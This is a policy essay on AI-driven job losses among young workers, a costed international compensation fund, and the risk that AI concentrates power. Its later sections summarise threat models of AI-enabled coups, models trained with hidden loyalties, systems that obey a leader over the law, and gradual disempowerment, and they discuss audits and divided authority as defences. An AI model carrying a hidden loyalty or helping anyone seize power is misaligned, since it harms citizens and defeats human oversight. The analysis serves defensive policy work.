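
Losing work to AI harms people but seldom wrongs them, so they have a better claim to a share of the gains than to damages. Anyone who defends automation by pointing to its total benefits has particular reason to accept that claim, because the defence is much weaker if those who lose work get nothing.

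### American, French and Canadian evidence

The most detailed American figures come from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compared how employment in each fifth had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

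Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

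The 19 per cent figure compares young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, so it is not the share who are out of work. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The exposed occupations would then employ 90 and the less exposed 110, a gap of 18 per cent (90 ÷ 110 = 0.82), although everybody has a job. Some switching may have happened, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only about 2 per cent. Switching is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because employment in every older age group grew.

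Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had started to diverge in some respects before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms.

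A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris counted hires instead of jobs and ranked more than 1,500 occupations by exposure to AI. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. This gap was 20.8 percentage points for people aged 21 to 29 and 3.8 points for workers over 50.

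ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the fall in the exposed occupations at 75,000 permanent hires a year. AI could explain only part of that fall, because hiring fell elsewhere too. The figures imply about 265,000 such hires a year at the start. If they had fallen by 7.5 per cent, as hiring did elsewhere, about 245,000 would have remained. There were only about 190,000, so the extra fall was about 55,000.

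The French study also surveyed about 6,000 firms on their AI use. Since late 2022, the trend in youth hiring had been weaker at the nearly 600 firms that reported intensive use than at the others, but Banque de France's *Generative AI* finds no significant difference in total employment between the two groups. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) explains that this does not establish that AI caused the weaker hiring, because the economists measured AI use only in early 2026, well after hiring had diverged. Higher interest rates, the end of the technology industry's pandemic boom and the growth of remote work may also have reduced hiring.

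Statistics Canada found little sign of an AI effect in labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that hiring of 15- to 29-year-olds fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs AI could more easily take over. In coding-intensive jobs, the hiring rate fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent in 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

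| Country and age group | Measure | Jobs most open to AI | Jobs least exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | People employed | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The Canadian age group is much broader and includes teenagers with jobs in shops and cafés, which could hide a problem among graduates. Canada has also faced American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations. But it also found that the risk of unemployment in those occupations began rising in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

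In France and the United States, the burden of lost work falls mainly on people trying to start a career. AI might cause this pattern by doing the routine work that firms used to give to beginners. But a slowdown of any kind could also cause it, because firms often respond by hiring less, and many of the people they would have hired are young. French law makes this response more likely because it restricts the dismissal of permanent staff. The age pattern is therefore good evidence of who bears the loss, but weaker evidence that AI caused it.

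Young people are not all in the same position either. Alliancy reports that in the exposed French occupations, 23 per cent fewer permanent contracts ended among people in their twenties, partly because fewer of them resigned. A 28-year-old accountant who found a job in 2021 may be secure, while her 22-year-old sister cannot get an interview.

Employers' explanations are less reliable than either set of records. American companies blamed AI for 21,490 layoffs in one monthly count in spring 2026, but DG Trésor warns that firms sometimes blame AI to hide other reasons. If a fund paid only workers whose employers blamed AI, a company could help its former staff by giving that explanation, but if the fund also charged those companies, they would stop giving it.

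### How many jobs are exposed in rich and poor countries

The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries, according to Daily Guardian's *AI to impact 60 pct of advanced economy jobs*. The Fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was still using the figure for advanced economies in February 2026, and explained in Business Today's *AI is like a tsunami hitting the labour market* (2026) that it includes jobs that AI improves as well as jobs it replaces.

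The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, has lower estimates for generative AI: 34 per cent of jobs in high-income countries, 25 per cent in upper-middle-income, 20 per cent in lower-middle-income and 11 per cent in low-income countries. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses more detailed surveys and estimates about 32 per cent for high-income and 15 per cent for low-income countries. Its index scores nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations by how easily generative AI could do them.

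A list of Polish job tasks describes work in poor countries imperfectly. Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in developing countries do much less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich ones, so the standard estimates probably exaggerate AI's effect there. But even in poor countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access, while many of those it could help do not. Job losses may therefore come before productivity gains. The ILO adds that the clerical jobs at risk are among the better ones in these countries and have often given women and young people a way into decent work.

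None of these figures measures job losses. For outsourcing in India and the Philippines, the evidence is still mostly individual accounts and industry totals, such as the recent growth in Philippine contact-centre jobs, which cannot isolate AI's effect. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, found that employment of young customer service representatives in the United States weakened while that of older ones held steady or grew. If the same happened in Manila, the industry could keep its experienced agents and still offer far fewer first jobs. Hiring records broken down by age, for clients that automated their calls and clients that did not, would be much more useful than another industry total.

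### Who would pay for a $100 billion fund

Suppose governments agree to raise $100 billion a year for people who lose work to AI or cannot find a first job because of it. They could divide the cost among the United States, China, the European Union and everyone else according to contribution to the harm, benefit from AI or ability to pay, with each percentage point equal to $1 billion a year.

This example measures contribution by share of computing power in large AI supercomputers. The UN panel puts the United States' share at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. The example assumes that the EU and the rest of the world have 5 per cent each.

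The example measures benefit by revenue from selling AI. National accounts do not report this revenue separately, so the example assumes shares of 80 per cent for the United States, 10 per cent for China and 5 per cent for each of the others. These are guesses, based on the largest developers and cloud companies being American.

For ability to pay, it counts national income above $7,500 per person, the threshold that Baer and colleagues chose for climate costs. To keep the sums simple, it applies the threshold to each country's average instead of to individuals, and uses round figures close to current ones:

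| | People | Income | Income above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $31 trillion | $28.5 trillion |
| China | 1,400 million | $20 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| European Union | 450 million | $22 trillion | $18.6 trillion |
| Other countries with averages above $7,500 | 1,300 million | $33 trillion | $23.3 trillion |

The bill then divides as follows, in billions of dollars:

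| Rule | United States | China | European Union | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Benefit | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Ability to pay | 36 | 12 | 23 | 29 |
| Equal mix of all three | 64 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Equal mix, with benefit measured by buyers' savings | 50 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Mix in which ability to pay counts for half | 57 | 12 | 14 | 17 |

Under the equal mix, the fund would cost about $190 a year for each American and $9 for each person in China.

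The fifth row changes only the measure of who benefits, from revenue from selling AI to buyers' savings. Revenue may be a poor guide, because the clients made most of the gain in the Philippine example. If 40 per cent of the savings go to the United States, 15 per cent to China, 20 per cent to the EU and 25 per cent to other countries, the American bill falls by more than $13 billion and the EU's rises by $5 billion. Nobody has measured these savings, so negotiators could easily dispute the shares.

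China pays between $10 billion and $15 billion under every principle in the table. The choice of principle matters much more to the United States and to rich countries without large AI industries. Japan and Britain would prefer to divide the bill by computing power. The United States would do best under ability to pay, because its share would not depend on what American companies did.

China's share is more sensitive to the income threshold. China's part of the ability-to-pay row would rise to $17 billion with no threshold and fall to zero with a threshold of $15,000, which is above the average Chinese income of about $14,300. Applying the threshold to individuals, as Baer and colleagues did, would keep China's richer citizens in the calculation.

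### Who would receive the money

The fund could pay countries according to how many workers AI might affect, or according to how many would be left without help. The second rule uses the formula for unrelieved loss (exposure × sensitivity × lack of capacity). The table below combines the ILO's exposure figures with assumed round numbers of workers. The calculation depends on two further assumptions: that exposed workers everywhere are equally likely to lose their jobs, and that adequate benefits or new work would reach 80 per cent of job losers in high-income countries and 40, 20 and 10 per cent in the other income groups.

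| | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 650 million | 1,300 million | 1,300 million | 300 million |
| Exposed to generative AI | 34% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Paid by number of exposed workers | $26bn | $39bn | $31bn | $4bn |
| Paid by vulnerability | $9bn | $41bn | $44bn | $6bn |

The vulnerability rule moves $17 billion from rich countries, mostly to lower-middle-income countries such as India. The poorest countries gain only $2 billion because few of their workers have jobs that AI could affect, so a fund for lost work is a poor way to help people such as subsistence farmers in Malawi.

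Using the IMF's higher estimates of exposed jobs instead of the ILO's would make little difference to how the money is divided, because the two organisations roughly agree about where those jobs are. Rich countries would get 26 per cent, middle-income countries 69 per cent and the poorest countries 5 per cent.

China has about 730 million workers. If the fund counts it as an upper-middle-income country, China would pay $12 billion under the equal mix and could claim about $22 billion based on its number of exposed workers. The US Congress would be very unlikely to approve that. Measuring each country's capacity separately would probably reduce China's claim. Governments could also reduce a country's entitlement as its income rises, as the Lowy Institute proposes for the climate fund.

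The fund would also have to pay only people who lost work, since dividing it among all 839 million exposed workers would give each about $119. If 2 per cent of them lost their jobs in a year and the fund paid them equally, each would receive almost $6,000. That is a year's pay for a call-centre agent in Manila who earns $6,000, but only about a month's pay for a typical American. Paying each person half their old wage would seem fairer to the American, and would send most of the money back to rich countries.

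### Plans that stop at the border

The plans closest to adoption cover one country or one state. The American economist Robert Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, offers a costed scheme to protect workers from AI's disruption of the labour market. The think tank Third Way wants the US government to improve unemployment insurance and add wage insurance, which The Hill describes as temporary payments for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. If wage insurance replaced half the lost pay, an accountant whose annual salary fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would receive $8,000 a year until the payments ended.

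Insurance avoids the question of blame, and wage insurance also rewards people for taking a new job. But it compares their new wage with their old one, so it cannot cover a graduate who has never found a job. The United States favoured older workers even more openly when, from 2002, its programme for people who lost their jobs to imports offered wage insurance only to those aged 50 or over. The American and French studies, however, find the largest gaps among people in their twenties.

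Unemployment insurance has a similar weakness. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that many freelancers don't pay in and can't expect benefits. Employers' contributions to some programmes rise when they dismiss people, though often only up to a limit. A firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave may pay nothing extra, even if it cuts as many jobs as a rival that dismisses staff.

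A government could help new workers by subsidising their first jobs, but it would also pay for many hires that would have happened anyway. Suppose France paid employers €5,000 for each young person they hired permanently in an exposed occupation. If this restored the 55,000 missing hires, France would have to subsidise all 245,000 hires, at a cost of about €22,000 for each extra job. If the subsidy restored fewer hires, each extra job would cost more. The subsidy may still be good value if a first job prevents years of low wages.

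Litan's and Third Way's plans start from the worker's loss, while Tom Steyer's starts from the use of AI. Steyer, a billionaire who was running for governor of California, proposed a "token tax" in May 2026. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes.) According to Common Dreams, technology companies would pay "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed", and the money would go into a state wealth fund. Part of the money would pay for the jobs in health care, housing construction and energy that Steyer wanted to guarantee to Californians displaced by AI.

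A guaranteed job is worth more than a small cheque to someone who wants to work, and the state could offer it soon after a layoff. The size of a token tax depends on the unit taxed. Suppose an automated call uses 10,000 tokens and the rate is a tenth of a cent. If the unit is one token, the tax is $10 a call, which may be more than a human agent costs, but if the unit is a thousand tokens, the tax is one cent. A token tax also applies the same rate to a pupil's algebra lesson as to a call that replaces an agent. Better software may do the same work with fewer tokens, so revenue could fall while job losses continued.

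State borders make the plan harder to justify on the basis of contribution or benefit. If the tax covered everything that Californian companies processed, a small business in Manila that used their models could help pay for construction jobs in Fresno, while call-centre agents who lost work to the same models would get nothing. If the tax covered only processing inside California, companies could avoid it by moving their data centres to Nevada.

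A Californian fund would be better than none, and state and national governments naturally answer first to their own voters. But domestic insurance works best where the people who gain from AI and the people who lose work to it share a government. In the Philippine example they don't, so even generous, well-designed American insurance could fail to help anyone in Manila.

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund shows that countries can share the cost of lost work. It uses the EU's common budget to help workers in member states retrain and look for jobs after large layoffs, including those caused by automation. The Dutch can therefore help pay to retrain a dismissed worker in Spain. Unlike EU member states, Ohio and Manila have no common budget or parliament. A member state can also normally apply only after at least 200 dismissals, so ten years of reduced hiring would not qualify.

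## Concentration of power: who must prevent it

Money can at least partly replace the income that the call-centre agents in Manila lose. AI could also give a few companies, officials or states so much control that other people can no longer vote them out, sue them, compete with them or manage without them. Size alone does not create this harm, since a developer with 80 per cent of a market has little lasting power if its customers can leave within a week. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain both how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

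Many specialists take the danger seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, those who rated "power centralization" gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 11 per cent if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. The category included unfair distribution of benefits, and a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures do not estimate the chance of a dictatorship.

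### Market dominance and national dependence

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one more copy of it. A developer with more customers can therefore charge each one less and still have more to spend on its next model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, warn that economies of scale could concentrate the market in a few firms, and that firms operating at several levels of the supply chain could weaken competition further. In March 2026, for example, the European Commission was investigating Meta for blocking rival chatbots from WhatsApp, according to the Bulgarian news site Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*.

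Dependence can also give power to the government that controls those firms. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who observed that much of the world's business passes through a few hubs, such as the dollar payment system. Whoever controls a hub can watch its users and cut them off.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) replies that market leaders seldom last. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further, arguing that models have already become a commodity, so no single developer will win the market.

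The figures support this reply for companies but not for countries. A common index of concentration squares each party's percentage share and adds up the results:

index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, and American merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Ten developers with equal market shares score 1,000, but if five are American and five are Chinese, the same market scores 5,000 when measured by country. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, puts the index for developers of frontier models at about 490 in 2025. Measured by country, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026.

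These scores are based on the number of models and don't measure how many customers use them. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample and American organisations released 68, but American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot sites that August, according to a RAND analysis cited by Lean.

The clearest evidence of national dependence came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government lifted the order on 1 July. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* notes that few institutions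 relied on these models yet, since Fable had been public for barely a week.

The order showed that one government could cut off the rest of the world overnight. It is poor evidence that developers dominate anyone, because Anthropic obeyed it immediately despite disagreeing with it.

### Seizing political power with AI

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or warn somebody. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking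 or weapons design.

If everyone who knows about a plot has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot with 500 participants stays secret less than 1 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰), while one with ten stays secret about 90 per cent of the time.

Sceptics can answer that no army is known to rely on AI so heavily that a leader could do without soldiers. Plotters would also face rival agencies and companies with capable systems of their own, and would have to trust software they could not fully test. This makes a sudden coup unlikely for now, but it is less reassuring about an elected leader who already commands the army and removes restraints one at a time.

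In 2026, Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including domestic surveillance. According to the Atlantic Council, the Defense Department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic is contesting the label in court. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* interprets the government's exclusion of Anthropic and its simultaneous agreement with OpenAI as a deliberate way to keep leverage over its suppliers. Competition between suppliers also makes one company's refusal a weak check, because the government can buy from another.

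In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six government AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found weak oversight and greater power to coerce people under both democratic and autocratic governments. Some systems were centrally controlled, while others divided responsibility among so many bodies that none had to answer for the result. The researchers chose systems used for surveillance, policing or information control, so they cannot show how common these problems are. Their evidence supports the claim that AI strengthens people already in office, but not that it can replace the people who carry out officeholders' orders.

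### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anybody planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work.

If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose out to those that do not. People will then have less to spend and less to gain from a strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their new wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

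People might grow richer while the share of spending they control shrank. Suppose they now decide how to spend $90 trillion in a $100 trillion economy, and later $180 trillion in a $1,800 trillion economy. They control twice as much money, but their share has fallen from 90 to 10 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for the land and energy that people need to live.

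Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as the cause of nearly everything. The account includes feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, although people have often organised against technologies they feared. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic pressure to wear it down.

Jedlička's objection is convincing against the view that the outcome is inevitable, but less so about timing. Resistance works best while employers still need workers, because a strike costs an employer little if software can do the strikers' jobs.

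So far the evidence concerns only the first steps of the argument. Young Americans' employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but total employment at the firms studied has grown. Neither trend shows that any government has become less responsive to its citizens.

### Why compensation comes too late

Suppose a hospital in Cebu had relied on Fable when the June order arrived. It could have calculated the extra costs of nineteen days without the model and sought compensation. Even if the US government had paid, it could still have cut the hospital off again the next month. The hospital would have needed a say in that decision, which compensation does not provide. Citizens who lose free elections are in a similar position, because their government no longer has to answer to them.

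Somebody also has to enforce compensation. If a president used AI to take control of the army and the courts, the victims would have to ask those same courts for an order against the president. A penalty for seizing power therefore deters plotters only to the extent that they expect to fail. A $10 billion penalty has an expected cost of $4 billion if they think they have a 60 per cent chance of success, and $1 billion if they think they have a 90 per cent chance.

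Duties to prevent a concentration of power must apply before it happens. Governments can set limits, for instance by banning models that obey one official regardless of the law. They can also widen access to AI or share control over decisions about it. An unnecessary limit causes delay and expense, but a later legislature can repeal it. If nobody sets a necessary limit in time, people not yet born may inherit rulers they cannot remove.

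### Applying the five principles

Preventing concentration of power means acting before the damage is done, so the contributor-pays principle has to apply to those who contribute to the risk. It works well for an engineer who trains a hidden loyalty into a model or an official who removes a safeguard, because each raises the risk through an identifiable decision, but it works badly for gradual disempowerment, because every firm that automates a job contributes a little.

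Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gain power should give some of it up. But they have the least reason to agree, and their new power helps them resist. Payments would not solve the problem, because a developer could give away half its profits and still decide which foreign ministries may use its models.

Assigning responsibility by ability to pay, or by capacity more generally, creates a sharper conflict. The US government and the frontier developers are the most able to prevent abuse, so the duty falls mainly on them. To carry it out, they may ask for more power to inspect rivals, block releases or choose trusted users. The June order used this kind of power, and the government justified the order on national security grounds.

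The conflict largely disappears if the duty of powerful actors is to accept limits on their power, since only they can do this and it does not make them more powerful. A developer can let outside auditors search its models for hidden loyalties. A government can publish its reasons for blocking a model and let a court review them, which is close to the transparent statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June.

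The vulnerability principle identifies who needs protection, and experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users extremely vulnerable to centralised power. But protection can leave people dependent on their protector. Suppose the United States offered the Philippines either $100 million a year in free access to models or one of fifteen votes on any decision to suspend a country's access. The vote would be worth less than the free access this year but more in a dispute with Washington, especially if other dependent countries had votes too.

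Young's social connection model suits concentration of power better than it suits compensation. Soldiers, civil servants and engineers can still refuse to help somebody seize power, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI will make their refusal irrelevant. The duty to refuse therefore falls on people working now. This duty is also more specific than those Young's model usually produces. An engineer who discovers a hidden loyalty in an AI system should report it, and legislators should protect engineers who do.

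### The case for a few careful hands

Some people would accept concentration as the price of safety. If a model can help somebody make a dangerous virus, each additional developer is another opportunity for a mistake. Suppose every developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of releasing such a model without safeguards. With *n* developers:

chance of at least one release = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance is 3 per cent with three developers and 26 per cent with thirty. Three developers could also agree to slow down more easily than thirty. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* accepts that the very best models may be too dangerous to release to the public. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI's benefits can spread dangerous capabilities or make competition between developers less safe. A government with guaranteed access might also use it to watch its critics.

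This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall published weights, but a much weaker one for letting the same few people decide everything else. Today's careful managers and officials may leave their jobs, or become less careful once nobody can replace them.

Restricting access can also weaken defenders. The Straits Times points out that if an attacker has a newer model than the defender, one extra vulnerability may be enough for the attack to succeed. Indian prime minister Narendra Modi argued after the June order that democracies need frontier models to protect their critical infrastructure, according to *Цей наказ Трампа налякав світ*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал.

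A better arrangement would keep the most dangerous model weights in a few secure places but divide authority over their use. For example, a defence ministry might need the consent of a legislative committee and a court before changing what a military model is allowed to do. Each body would need a specific duty. Otherwise, each could leave the checking to the others, as happened in some of the systems that Sania and colleagues studied.

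### Whom each remedy binds and what it costs

| Remedy | Whom it binds | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Dominant companies | Years of litigation | Does not restrain governments |
| Public stake with votes | The developer's managers | Buying or taking the shares | May give the government more power |
| Foreign stake | The developer's managers | Hundreds of billions of dollars for real influence | Cannot override the developer's government |
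| Shared computing facilities | The countries that fund them | Five to ten years of investment | Still need foreign chips |
| Guaranteed access | The developer's home government | Less freedom to stop misuse | Users remain dependent |
| Limits on AI loyalties, with audits | Developers and armed forces | Some speed and secrecy | Fail if the auditors answer to the plotters |

Competition law already exists, but it is slow. An American court found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of online advertising. It did not decide on remedies until September 2026, and it refused to break up the business, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

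Antitrust law may also discourage useful agreements. Legal 500 describes a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, reports that a senior American official wants to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. A narrow exemption for sharing test results would help without letting developers fix prices.

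*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) discusses another proposal, to regulate large models as common carriers. Developers, like railways, would have to serve customers on equal terms. This would stop a developer from favouring its own products, but it would not stop a government from ordering the developer to exclude foreigners.

Shares carry votes as well as dividends, so the public stake in the Sanders bill could restrain managers. It could also give the government a second way to control companies it already regulates and hires. Foreign governments would need a large stake to have much influence. If a company's rules required three-quarters of the votes for major changes, a group of countries holding 26 per cent could block them. That stake would cost $364 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI reportedly sought, and no shareholder could have voted down the June order.

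Many governments are trying to build their own AI instead. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026, according to *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The article also cites an estimate that developers had used Nvidia chips to train 92 per cent of such national language models. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford report with a similar conclusion. Buyers of these systems often gain control over where the machines are and whose laws apply, but not over the underlying technology.

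Pooling the money would make it go further. Stauffacher proposes regional computing centres modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. These models could be useful without matching the most advanced ones. For example, a tax office that loses access to an American model needs only a replacement good enough to keep collecting taxes.

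Guaranteed access would bring results sooner. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed a network of "trusted partners" that would keep access to American models during future restrictions. Stauffacher would extend the idea to a global bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states accepted restrictions in return for peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept their side. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can also coerce a country whose policies it dislikes by threatening to withdraw access. Any guarantee should therefore require notice, published reasons and an independent appeal.

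A promise is more credible if the party receiving it has something to withhold. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends that middle powers control a part of the supply chain that the United States needs. The Netherlands has such a position because the Dutch company ASML has a near-total monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Malawi has nothing comparable. The Atlantic Council therefore urges African governments to negotiate as a bloc, since building their own computing capacity could take a decade, and Washington is deciding on access now.

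Giving other countries wider access to AI would do little to prevent a coup in a country that has frontier developers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI systems that help anyone seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to advanced capabilities. The American and Chinese governments would have to impose most of these limits on themselves, and each will worry that the other is cheating. But a hidden loyalty in an army's software endangers the government that uses it, so even rival governments have a selfish reason to look for one.

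### Signs that power is becoming entrenched

Failed attempts to correct an abuse would be better evidence that power is entrenched than any market share. According to 聯合新聞網, the June order ended within three weeks, after Anthropic and the government reached a security agreement. It would be more worrying if Washington made such restrictions permanent, sorted countries into tiers and gave excluded countries no way to appeal. 聯合新聞網 also cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials are considering limits on foreign use of China's best models. If both the United States and China restricted access, threatening to switch suppliers would no longer give anyone much leverage.

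Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If that gap grew from months to years, a country that lost access to the best models would have no good substitute. Governments could measure their dependence by running a ministry on a different model for a week each year. If restoring normal service took two days in the first test and two months in the fifth, the ministry would be losing its ability to switch models.

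Inside a country, the signs to watch for are that officials ignore court rulings against them, inspectors lose access to military AI systems, and security services replace people who might refuse an order. Gradual disempowerment would have different signs, because courts and elections could continue as before. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would fall steeply, and strikes and changes of government would no longer alter policy.
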